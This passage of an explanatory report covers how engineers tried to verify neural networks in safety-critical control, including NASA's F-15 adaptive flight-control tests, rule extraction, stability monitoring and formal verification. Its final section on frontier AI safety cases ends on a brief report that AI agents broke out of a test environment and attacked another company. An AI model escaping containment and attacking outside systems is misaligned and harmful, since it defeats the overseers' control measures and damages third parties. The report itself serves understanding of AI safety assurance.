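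The constraints on slope become hard to apply with even fewer inputs. With one input, the designers can ensure that no more than two rules apply at once. With three inputs, eight rules apply at once if each input falls where two sets overlap, and with ten inputs, 1,024 do. There is then no single join between two neighbouring rules, so engineers would need a different method to prove that the output changes smoothly.

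Designers could instead write rules only for the combinations that matter. Many combinations may be physically impossible, and 10,000 well-chosen rules might handle everything that a plant normally does. But with ten inputs, those rules would cover only about 0.1% of all combinations. If the designers chose them from plant records, they would miss any combination that the records did not contain, such as the failed pump at high pressure in a cool tank. The system could detect that no rule applied, but it would need a safe action for every such case, and the network would violate its constraint that every valid input belongs to some set.

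Designers can also leave inputs out of a rule, which is an efficient way to cover simple hazards. For example, "If the pressure is high and the pump has failed, open the valve" omits the other eight inputs, so it covers 390,625 combinations. However, the rule gives the same output for all of them, and the SCANN's constraints forbid a narrower rule inside its range, so the designers could not add an exception without changing the constraints.

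Engineers can also divide the network into modules. Two five-input modules need 3,125 rules each, and a third module that combines their outputs needs only 25, for a total of 6,275. Engineers can then cover every combination of inputs within each module and review the modules separately. However, they cannot see combinations that span the first two modules, because each passes only a single number to the third.

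Suppose one module reads the tank's pressure and temperature while another monitors the pump. High pressure in a cool tank is harmless while the pump works, so the first module might output the same low number for it as for low pressure. If the pump then fails, the final module has no information that the pressure is high, and it leaves the valve shut. The designers could avoid this by giving high pressure in a cool tank its own number, but only if they already knew that the combination mattered.

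## Neural networks in NASA's F-15 flight-control programme

NASA flew neural networks on an F-15, whereas the York group tested its network only on a simulated engine. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme aimed to help pilots keep control after damage that the designers had not foreseen. Nobody could collect examples of every kind of damage beforehand, so the network had to learn in flight.

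The aircraft, NASA 837, was a heavily modified F-15B fighter based at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California. Engineers had added two canards (small movable surfaces ahead of the wings) and removed every mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Computers moved all the surfaces, so software could simulate a failure and then cancel it.

### The first generation

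A flight controller needs the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how much a force or turning effect changes with, for example, the position of a tail surface or the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that a network with frozen weights replaced the large tables that normally hold these numbers. The network used little memory, and NASA flew it in 1999 and 2002.

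Engineers had mistakenly trained this network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones. They realised this only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch (nose up and down). When the programme restarted in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to find out whether a second network could learn to correct it.

The second network learned in flight. A separate algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, compared them with the first network's values, and marked each difference as valid or invalid. The second network learned only from the valid differences. The algorithm originally estimated 26 derivatives, but the team cut the number to 13 because the pilot's inputs moved several surfaces together, which made their effects hard to separate.

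In the summer of 2003 the second network ran on board, but the aircraft only recorded its outputs and transmitted them to the ground, without passing them to the controller. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the system detected an error of more than 50% in the derivative relating pitching to angle of attack. When engineers put the new values into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of the standard levels.

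This is good evidence that the system could find a real error in flight. It is weaker evidence for the network, because the values tested in the simulator were averages of the estimation algorithm's valid results. The network's role was to smooth these estimates and store them for each flight condition.

### A network that grows in flight

The learning network was a dynamic cell structure, a relative of Kohonen's self-organising map. Unlike Kohonen's map, it can add units and change which ones are neighbours. Jorgensen (1997), in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, developed the network for the F-15 at NASA's Ames Research Center and tested it in simulations that included a jammed tail surface, a sensor failure and air turbulence.

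*Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) describes the two rules by which this type of network learns. For each new input, the program finds the two nearest units. It moves the nearest one and its connected neighbours towards the input, as in Kohonen's method. It also sets the strength of the connection between the two nearest units to 1, weakens the other connections by a constant factor, and deletes any that fall below a threshold. With a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, a connection is deleted after seven steps without being reset to 1. In the usual design, the program adds new units where the network's errors have been largest.

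Engineers can test the learning program before flight, but not every network it might produce after damage, because the network's size, connections and stored values will depend on the damage and on the conditions the aircraft then passes through. Two pilots who fly the same damaged aircraft differently will end up with different networks.

### One rule for each unit

Darrah and colleagues at the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia wanted to know whether extracted rules could help verify such a network. They adapted a method that other researchers had designed for radial basis function networks. During training, the program records which unit is nearest to each example. For each unit, it then finds the smallest and largest value of each input among that unit's examples. These ranges become the conditions of a single rule for that unit.

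They first tried the method on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained the network on four fifths of the flowers, compared the network and its rules on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every flower. The rules agreed with the network 82% of the time, disagreeing on about 27 of the 150 flowers.

Darrah and colleagues then trained the network on data from an F-15 simulator. One of the resulting rules applies between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, at altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234 feet, and within narrow ranges of angle of attack and sideslip. It puts one of the pitching derivatives between 0.346 and 0.409, whereas the network outputs a single value. The researchers did not measure how well the flight rules agreed with the network, and wrote that they were still looking for a way to do so.

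Gaps between the rules probably explain some of the disagreement. Every input has a nearest unit, so the units' regions leave no gaps, but the rules describe boxes drawn around the training examples, and these boxes need not touch. The next published rule stops at 20,264 feet, and the third covers only lower altitudes. None of the three applies at 20,268 feet, where the network still produces an output. The network also produces outputs that no rule covers far outside the training data, where damage may take the aircraft.

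A later, geometric version of the method produced rules that agreed completely with a trained network, but Darrah and colleagues had already warned that an exact description of the regions might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

The researchers mainly used the rules to check ranges against the project's written requirements. For instance, if the network's first two units started with all their values at zero, a rule might include an altitude of zero, which an engineer would immediately see was outside the permitted flight conditions. Engineers could also compare neighbouring rules to see whether the derivatives changed smoothly, or extract the rules again after a simulated failure to see what the network had learned. These checks are useful when there is no full specification, but they would miss a wrong value within its permitted range. Each set of rules also describes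 the network at only one moment.

### Monitoring the network as it learns

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University proposed monitoring the network continuously instead. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, they combined a novelty detector with a monitor of the network's learning and tested both on simulator data.

The novelty detector applies a mathematical transformation to data from normal flight, then finds the smallest sphere that contains the transformed data. The transformation lets the boundary follow the shape of the original data. Liu and colleagues fitted the detector to 800 readings from 40 seconds of normal flight. They then simulated two failures, a jammed stabilator (one of the two horizontal tail surfaces) and the loss of half an aileron (a wing surface that controls roll). The detector responded to both failures, and more strongly to the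 damaged aileron.

This detector is harder to use than the one in the Aston guidelines because the F-15 network has to learn from unfamiliar inputs. In the guidelines, the network was frozen, and an unfamiliar input was a reason to distrust it. Liu and colleagues wanted to block unreliable data before it reached the F-15 network, but distance from normal flight alone cannot distinguish a jammed tail surface from a faulty sensor.

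The second monitor uses a method devised by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a function V of the network's state that is zero at the desired solution and positive everywhere else. If no learning step can increase V, a network that starts near the solution stays near it. If every step reduces V, the network also approaches the solution.

A single stored value w shows how such a proof works. Suppose the correct value is t, and each step moves w by ε(t − w). Each step then multiplies the error, t − w, by 1 − ε, so it multiplies the squared error, V, by (1 − ε)². With ε at 0.1, V falls by 19% at every step, wherever w started. If w is 0 when a failure changes t from 0 to 1, V jumps to 1 and falls below 0.01 after 22 steps, which takes about a second at the simulator's 20 readings per second.

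The proof assumes that t stays fixed after the failure. If t keeps changing, V can rise as fast as learning reduces it. The proof shows only that the network will fit its data, even if the data come from a faulty sensor. Once the network's outputs reach the controller, they change the aircraft's motion and therefore the data the network learns from next. A proof about the network alone does not show that the network, controller and aircraft are stable together.

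*Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues, 2003) analyses the network's stability mathematically. Liu and colleagues proposed using stability proofs of this kind to decide when the monitor had to run. The monitor calculates four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which measure different aspects of how far the network is from fitting its data. Their values spiked at each failure, then returned almost to zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds, for the jammed stabilator, but took longer for the damaged aileron.

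A spike is a useful warning that the network has not yet adapted, but it comes in the first seconds after the failure, when the pilot may need the network most. When the values return to zero, learning has settled, but the network's corrections may still be unsafe.

### The second generation

NASA abandoned the dynamic cell structure when it designed its second system. The team was still implementing this system when Williams-Hayes (2005) described it. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports the 2006 flights, in which the networks did have authority over the controls. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. Three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw (nose left and right), added corrections to its commands. They learned from the difference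 between the aircraft's actual and desired motion, so they did not need information about what had failed.

These networks were very simple. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe each one as essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. The pitch network had seven weights, the roll network six and the yaw network ten. Each weight changed according to the rule

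rate of change of W = −G(EB + L|E|W)

Here E is the error in the aircraft's response, B is the input for the weight W, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero. The program updated the weights 80 times a second.

The software restricted learning by capping the size of each weight and ignoring errors inside a "dead zone". To set the dead zone, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with no simulated failure and added 20% to the errors they observed. The networks would then have little effect on an undamaged aircraft.

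The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so NASA also needed protection against a sudden wrong output. The main flight computers contained a "floating limiter", which let the network's command move freely inside a window that slowly followed it. If the command moved too quickly, the limiter held it at the edge of the window, and if this continued, the limiter disconnected the research system. A command outside a wider, fixed range disconnected the system immediately.

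In an invented example, the window extends 2 units either side of its centre, the centre can move 1 unit per second, and the fixed range is ±10. A correction that grows from 0 to 8 over ten seconds passes unchanged, but one that jumps from 0 to 8 is cut to about 2 at first, and the system disconnects if the limiter has to keep limiting it. This protects against the jump that the SCANN's constraints allowed when a single learning step changed a rule's output. In the York argument, the limiter would be evidence for G5, because it restricts outputs whatever the network has learned.

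### Flight tests with a frozen tail surface

In one set of tests, software froze the left stabilator at its normal position for level flight, or at 2° or 4° from it. The two stabilators normally control both pitch and roll, so with one frozen, moving the stick forward or back also rolled the aircraft. NASA aimed for the networks to improve handling by a full level after a simulated failure.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 are Level 1, and a 7 is Level 3. The pilots also rated pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections make the aircraft swing back and forth, on a scale where higher numbers are again worse. The table gives the ratings for holding position precisely.

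| Frozen position | Pilot | Handling, networks off | Handling, networks on | Oscillation, networks off | Oscillation, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| 2° away | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| 4° away | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
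| 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

The networks did not improve handling consistently, and twice they left Pilot B with Level 3 handling in roll. The pilots' learning also complicates the comparison. When Pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at its normal position and the networks off, he rated the same task 5. An unrelated fault ended that flight before he could switch the networks on. On a later flight with the same failure, and the networks still off, he rated it 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, which left the networks less to correct.

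Because the networks had few weights, the engineers could trace the roll oscillation to its cause. They put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. In the case they examined, one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch network, had grown to 0.33. Setting it to zero restored the normal roll response but increased the unwanted pitching. Changing a roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

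The roll network had not made this change itself because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it react to unimportant errors. Every weight was within its permitted range during the oscillation, so limits on individual weights were not enough to ensure good handling with a pilot in the loop.

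### Flight tests with reduced stability

The second type of failure made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable, and the software multiplied this movement by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 means normal operation, and a negative multiplier reverses the movement.

The first tests were inconclusive because the failures were milder than the simulator had predicted. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports later flights with more severe failures. He calculated the gain margin, here meaning how much weaker the controller's response could become before the aircraft went unstable. The table converts his figures from decibels to percentages.

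| Canard multiplier | Margin without adaptation | Margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

With a multiplier of −1.5, adaptation more than doubled the margin. This is the clearest benefit in the flight results, and it did not depend on a pilot's opinion. But the margin calculation treats the weights as constant, although they kept changing in flight. When the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the weights changed further and one reached its limit.

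The continued learning made the aircraft follow the desired motion more closely, but it also made the controller's response stronger. Too strong a response reduces the stability margin at high frequencies and can eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule had no measurement of this margin, so it would react only once oscillations had begun. Bosworth suggested including the stability margin in the learning rule, or relaxing the desired motion after a failure so that the network did not strengthen the controller's response as much. NASA later flew a redesigned adaptive controller, which performed significantly better.

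### What kept the aircraft safe

The networks' simplicity made them somewhat safer. They did not harm the handling of the undamaged aircraft, and engineers could explain their worst behaviour afterwards. But most of the protection came from the conditions under which they were tested. NASA had planned from the start to test in a limited range of flight conditions. In 2006 this meant flying between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below the speed of sound, and the pilots rated the handling at a single speed and altitude. Engineers allowed only manoeuvres that they expected to load the structure to no more than 70% of its design limit, although the ailerons reached 84% a few times.

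The pilots practised in simulators and had three ways to disconnect the system. Engaging it with a failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved and checked each selection. When flying in formation, the pilots stayed further from the other aircraft than usual in case the system disconnected unexpectedly.

The limiter did not interfere with normal flying, and in a later presentation Bosworth attributes all the safety disconnections to very aggressive pilot inputs. Such disconnections were acceptable in a test, but after real damage a pilot may have to manoeuvre aggressively to avoid a collision or recover control, and could then lose the network's help.

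Bomben and colleagues also acknowledge that the system needed a lot of tuning to work across its range of flight conditions, and that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The engineers knew which failures they were going to simulate and could adjust the dead zones, limits and inputs before the flights, so good results on those failures are weak evidence that the system would handle one nobody had considered.

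The fallback depended on the failures being simulated, because disconnecting the research system returned the pilot to an intact aircraft with its proven controller. The team still excluded larger stabilator failures, because the sudden return to normal could have jolted the aircraft too violently. If a stabilator had really jammed, disconnecting the network would have left the pilot flying a damaged aircraft with a controller designed for an undamaged one. That might be worse than keeping the network on, so a safety case for operational use could not rely on the fallback as the test flights did.

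## Why the methods were judged incomplete

Engineers who have no intact aircraft to fall back on, as NASA's test pilots did, must show beforehand that a network will not cause harm. Safety arguments built on readable rules take much the same form, and they depend on four premises:

1. Engineers can specify hazardous behaviour in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.
2. Hazard analysis finds all the relevant cases.
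3. The analysis applies to the network that actually runs.
4. The method still works at the size the task needs.

If all four premises are true and the network passes its checks, it is safe to use. Most published criticism is about neural networks in general and addresses one premise at a time, so applying it to the York methods takes some inference.

### Specifying what a camera should recognise

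The relief valve easily satisfies the premise about specification. Its inputs are measurements with fixed meanings, and the physics of the tank connects them to the hazard. The rule "Open the valve if the pressure is at least 0.9 and the pump has failed" mentions only the network's inputs and output, so a computer can check it. The York limits for the simulated aircraft engine were similar, giving a range of vane angles for each range of shaft speeds.

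Now suppose a network has to find pedestrians in camera images so that a car can brake. The rule "If there is a pedestrian in the car's path, report one" is just as clear to a person, but the network's inputs are the colour values of individual pixels, and nobody knows how to express "pedestrian" as a condition on those values.

One difficulty is that a pixel has no fixed meaning. If an input P represents pressure, a high value always means high pressure, but a bright pixel may belong to a coat, a headlight or a wet road. If a pedestrian in the image takes one step to the left, thousands of pixel values change but the correct answer stays the same.

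Listing every pattern that a pedestrian could form in an image would be impractical. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high can occupy 493 × 463 = 228,259 positions in an image 512 pixels square. Allowing for ten sizes, ten postures and ten kinds of lighting gives roughly 228 million patterns for one person in one set of clothes, not counting those in which a parked car hides half of the person.

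Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, use images of this size to explain why developers can't train a network on every possible input. With about 16.8 million colours per pixel, the number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits. A large number of inputs does not by itself rule out a specification. A short rule separates dangerous pressure readings from the rest, even though there are infinitely many possible readings, but nobody has found a comparable rule for images of pedestrians.

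If engineers had a program that could decide from the pixels whether an image contained a pedestrian, they could use it instead of the network. In practice, they ask people to label sample images and then count the network's errors. This is still black-box testing, which the York group had wanted to move beyond.

Extracting rules from the trained network doesn't solve the problem either. An expert can judge a rule such as "open if H and P", but not "report a pedestrian if pixel 40,117 is above 0.6 and pixel 40,118 is below 0.3". Kurd and Kelly had suggested analysing networks in terms of basic functions from the field of application. For images, these might be filters that detect edges. An engineer can understand an edge filter and check that part of the network computes one, but would still need a rule that defines a pedestrian in terms of edges, and nobody has that rule either.

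Forsberg and colleagues, who worked at Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab in Sweden, add that "good perception" has no universal definition. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to land. On the approach, the network must not mistake a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, it must not miss debris or a vehicle on the runway, but mistaking a fire truck for a car hardly matters.

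Engineers measure these two kinds of success separately. Precision is the share of the network's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. If 100 out of 1,000 images show the object, a network on a cautious setting might find 80 and raise two false alarms, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 80%. On a more sensitive setting, it might find 99 and raise 99 false alarms, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 99%. The cautious setting suits the search for a runway and the sensitive one suits the search for debris, although in practice both would need far better figures.

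Safety engineers can write requirements like these for error rates, but such requirements don't state which output is hazardous for a particular image. An engineer needs that information to prove that a network will never produce the hazardous output. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that developers can obtain only a statistical description of such a network's function, and that requirements based on its internal structure "need another approach". They do not discuss the York methods, but the York argument depends on this kind of requirement.

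Some driving tasks are easier to specify. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network that predicts motion on a highway. They wanted to guarantee that it would never suggest moving into the right-hand lane when another vehicle was already to the right. If the network receives the positions of nearby vehicles as numbers, this requirement is as easy to write down as the valve's rule.

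However, some other component has to supply those positions. If it misses a lorry, the motion network can satisfy its rule and still suggest steering into the lorry. The York engine controller had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its constraints assumed that the speed reading was correct. Engineers can duplicate and calibrate a simple device such as a pressure sensor, but a component that finds lorries in images is probably another neural network, with the same specification problem.

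### Hazards that do not appear in the rules

Even when engineers can specify hazards, they have to find them all. Reviewers of a rule set can overlook a missing rule or accept a wrong number because it looks plausible. Even if every rule is correct, they can miss a hazard that arises only when the system runs.

The sound valve network opens the valve at a pressure above 0.75 when the pump has failed and the tank is cool. Opening the valve lowers the pressure, so the valve shuts, the pressure rises and the valve opens again. If each cycle takes two seconds, the valve opens 43,200 times a day. A valve built for 100,000 openings would wear out in just over two days and might then stick shut, even though every decision followed the approved rule. Engineers would find this problem by simulating the valve and tank together, or by asking during hazard analysis what happens if the output fluctuates.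 They would be unlikely to find it by reading "open if P and F". The roll oscillation in NASA's F-15 was a real example of a problem that appeared only in operation, even though every weight was within its limit.

The York lifecycle addresses missing rules by combining expert knowledge with training data, so that each can supply cases the other lacks. If the experts miss one dangerous combination in ten, and the data independently lack one in ten, only one in 100 is missing from both. But events that have never happened tend to be missing from both expert knowledge and plant records. If both lack the same tenth of the combinations, using them together gives no extra protection. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but nobody can measure it, because that would require knowing which combinations are missing, and engineers would add any they knew about.

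A single analysis before deployment might also not be enough, because conditions may change afterwards. Kurd and colleagues implicitly acknowledged this when they proposed revising an engine's limits in flight.

Conventional software also depends on hazard analysis that might be incomplete, and defenders can fairly reply that nobody rejects it for that reason. The objection is still stronger for networks, because developers tend to use them for the tasks they understand least.

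### From the approved rules to the running software

The York methods are strongest on the premise that the analysis covers the network in use. A fuzzy self-organising map has no fidelity problem, and the SCANN's learning program keeps the network within the limits engineers have analysed.

Even an exact set of rules describes a mathematical function, which a computer may not compute correctly. Forsberg and colleagues warn about transient hardware faults, which change a stored value without causing permanent damage. Specialised neural-network chips are often vulnerable because they contain a lot of memory.

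A single changed bit can make the valve dangerous. In the usual 32-bit format, a computer stores 2 as a 0 for the sign, then a 1, then thirty 0s. If the 1 changes to a 0, the stored number becomes 0. If this happens to the weight on F, the sound valve network calculates 4 + 0 − 5 = −1 for high pressure with a failed pump and leaves the valve shut, even though the approved rules and the program are unchanged.

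Engineers can deal with such faults by taking a vote among three copies or using codes that detect and correct altered bits. Forsberg and colleagues also describe a small second network that monitors the outputs of a large one for evidence of these errors, with impressive results on road signs. The small network has to be trained correctly too, which makes the system more complex.

The tools that build and run a network can also introduce faults. *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) points out that nobody had qualified tools such as TensorFlow, Google's widely used machine-learning software, for safety work. A network that processes images usually needs such a tool, but a SCANN with four rules doesn't, because a programmer can write it in a few pages of ordinary code.

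### When the task is large

The York approach does not work on large tasks because the number of fuzzy rules grows too quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs were already too many, and a colour image 512 pixels square has 786,432, three for each pixel. With only two fuzzy sets per input, "dark" and "bright", the number of combinations would have about 237,000 digits.

Other readable models can also become hard to verify as they grow, even when each part is easy to read. Wang and Chung's 2022 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, describes decision trees as naturally explainable and easier to analyse than networks, but reports that methods for verifying large collections of trees struggled with the number of possible combinations. One later method improved performance by several orders of magnitude, so the limit for trees is not fixed.

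### How the defenders can reply

Kurd and Kelly were willing to certify a network for only part of a function. For the valve, a few lines of code can check whether the readings fall within the certified part.

A camera network needs a much more complicated method to decide whether an image is familiar. Forsberg and colleagues note that a network may be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. They describe a comparison by Henne and co-workers of several ways to estimate a network's uncertainty, all of which did better than the network's own confidence scores. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers but also marked more correct answers as uncertain. Such estimates make partial certification possible in principle for cameras, but the safety case then depends on their accuracy, which engineers again have to establish by testing.

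Engineers can also bound a system's outputs without understanding the network. A limit on the car might help, although a limit on the network's own output would not, as with the valve. Suppose a vehicle has a simple distance sensor, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h) it needs 5 metres to stop, and at 15 metres per second it needs 30. A slow shuttle could therefore rely on a short-range sensor to stop for anything in its path, regardless of the output of its camera network.

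This works well where slow movement is acceptable and stopping is safe. Engineers used this kind of interlock before neural networks, and the safety argument depends mainly on the sensor and the brakes. Forsberg and colleagues proposed surrounding a network with several different monitors for similar reasons. They had built only a small part of their design, and expected a real safety-critical implementation to be extremely difficult because of both the network's intended function and the monitors.

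The most convincing defence of the methods is to limit them to control tasks with a few meaningful inputs, where all four premises can be close to true. Engineers can then state the hazards, simulate the plant, read every rule and check the arithmetic. The York engine study and the networks that replaced aircraft lookup tables both fit this description.

However, the York argument allows a network only where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages, and conventional software is often good enough for small control tasks. That leaves tasks that are simple enough to check but still benefit from learning. An engine controller that adapts to wear may be one, and so a sensible application, but there may not be many others.

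### Who used the York methods

Wang and Chung searched three decades of research on AI in safety-critical systems, found 3,087 papers and selected 92 for close reading. Of these, 17 were on neural networks that are not deep (deep networks have many layers). Kurd was an author of five of the 17. Only one of the 17 appeared after 2007, while nearly all the papers on deep networks date from 2016 or later. Researchers had largely moved on to deep networks before anyone settled whether the York methods worked for the earlier ones.

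The review mentions only one evaluation of a SCANN, Kurd and Kelly's own gas-turbine study. Wang and Chung describe this as a test on a real-world problem and accept that it showed the approach was feasible. Their description is too generous, since all the results came from a simulated engine.

The papers reviewed here do not report that anyone independently tested a SCANN, that a regulator certified one, or that a company put one into service. This is only weak evidence that none of these things happened, because a review of academic papers could easily miss an industrial project. When Kurd and Kelly wrote in 2007 that the SCANN allowed certified learning, they meant that its design could support certification, not that an authority had granted it.

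Other reviewers were pessimistic about neural networks in general. Hessami and Sutherland wrote that proving such systems acceptably safe "is considered impossible in the current state of the art". A main reason they gave was the difficulty of showing how a network reaches a conclusion, and they suggested isolating networks from the rest of the system. Forsberg and colleagues concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems would justify the effort. Both judgements were about what engineers could demonstrate at the time, and neither paper reports trying a SCANN.

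### Proof without readable rules

Researchers who still wanted white-box evidence found they could prove properties of a network without translating it into rules. Thrun had done this in 1995 with validity interval analysis. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checks properties of ReLU networks.

Each ReLU unit is either on, and outputs its weighted sum, or off, and outputs zero. Once a program fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula that it can check with standard methods. Suppose a network with one input x and two ReLU units computes

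y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2. If x is at most 1, both units are off and y is 0. If x is between 1 and 3, only the first unit is on, so y is x − 1, which is at most 2. If x is above 3, both are on and y is exactly 2. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so these cases cover every input and the proof is complete.

A network of n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with the linear parts of the problem and splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. Unlike Thrun's method, it is designed to produce either a proof or a counterexample whenever it finishes. Katz and colleagues used it on networks of 300 ReLU units designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft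 and the two speeds, so engineers could specify properties as they could for the valve.

For images, researchers mostly prove a property that does not require defining the object. They take one image and show that no small change to its pixels, say up to 1% in brightness, alters the network's answer. This matters because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network fail completely. Attackers can search for such changes, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples.

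The proof covers every image within the chosen range, which testing could never do, but that range doesn't include an image of the same pedestrian one step to the left. The proof also doesn't show that the network's original answer was right, so if the network wrongly reports an empty road, the proof only guarantees that it will give the same wrong answer under small changes.

In 2022 Wang and Chung found that verification research on deep networks focused mainly on adversarial examples and that network size still limited the methods. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can check some image networks with millions of weights, mainly by calculating bounds layer by layer and splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose. This is progress on scale, and the checks apply to the weights of the network in use. The tools help much less with specification, because their faster proofs still cover only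 robustness.

### Arguing from data and tests

York's own 2021 guidance, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), builds the case for a network mainly from the network's requirements, data and test results, and does not require readable rules. It keeps the structured safety argument in GSN and still derives requirements from system hazards.

For the pedestrian detector, the engineers might start with the hazard that the car hits someone, then require the network to detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 30 metres, by day and night and in rain. The training data would have to include enough people in each of these conditions, including children and wheelchair users. A separate team would test the network on images that its developers had not seen, and the engineers would check that the camera and car met the same assumptions in use. These steps cover the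 conditions and the acceptable error rate, which are what an engineer can reasonably specify about perception.

The argument is weaker than the one the York group had hoped for in 2003, because it gives no guarantee about any particular image. By the 3/n rule, supporting the 99.9% figure also takes about 3,000 independent detections without a miss, and 30 consecutive video frames of one person don't count as 30 independent tests. But engineers can apply the method to a network that is far too large to read.

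Readable explanations can still support a safety case. Wang and Chung describe a 2020 argument pattern by Ward and Habli, which uses GSN to argue that a machine-learning model is interpretable enough for its purpose. Interpretability is one claim in a larger safety case here, whereas the earlier York work had tried to base the safety case on it.

Other guidance developed alongside AMLAS. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published a list of assurance objectives for autonomous systems and compared them with those of AMLAS. One objective, that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training, resembles the York goal G4. The club had applied the objectives to several projects but did not yet consider them "proven through use", and wrote that their justification was still much stronger in theory than in practice. Two decades after the first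 York proposal, there was more guidance but still little evidence of how well it prevented accidents.

### Standards and regulators

In 2022 Wang and Chung still described IEC 61508 as not recommending AI for safety-related systems. Newer documents have supplemented the standard, including the technical report that Standards Australia reissued and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024.

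The European aviation regulator, EASA, worked with the company Daedalean on a development cycle for neural networks. Forsberg and colleagues describe it as W-shaped, like the York lifecycle, but its purpose is to bring the training, validation and test data under the same control as the rest of the design. The cycle assumes that the system doesn't change during normal operation, and EASA's 2024 guidance likewise covers only networks that stop learning before approval. This restriction rules out the adaptation that the York group most wanted to preserve, but it means engineers don't have to analyse every network that learning might produce.

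Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was still developing its regulatory approach to AI in 2025. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, HSE researchers Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. They classed 21% as control of plant or equipment, including systems that adjust fill levels and monitor for overpressure. The survey respondents were volunteers, mostly reached through LinkedIn, so the percentages may not represent industry as a whole. The examples still show that companies no longer confine AI to giving advice, as they mostly did when HSE reviewed neural networks in 2001.

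Companies reported familiar safety measures, including human approval of critical decisions, automatic shutdown and separate safety systems without AI. Respondents also worried that workers would rely too much on AI and lose their own skills, which would weaken human approval as a safeguard. Some didn't know what kind of AI they were using, including in almost a quarter of the computer vision cases. Those companies could hardly have built a safety case around the network's internal structure.

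### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to adopt safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to the debate about such cases from York. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring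 their actions, and do not cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Specification is even harder here than for pedestrians, because a general-purpose model can write text, run programs and use other software, and nobody can list every harmful sequence of actions. Containment, like an interlock, avoids part of that problem, because cutting off a model's internet access blocks many harmful actions without anyone having to describe them. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which led 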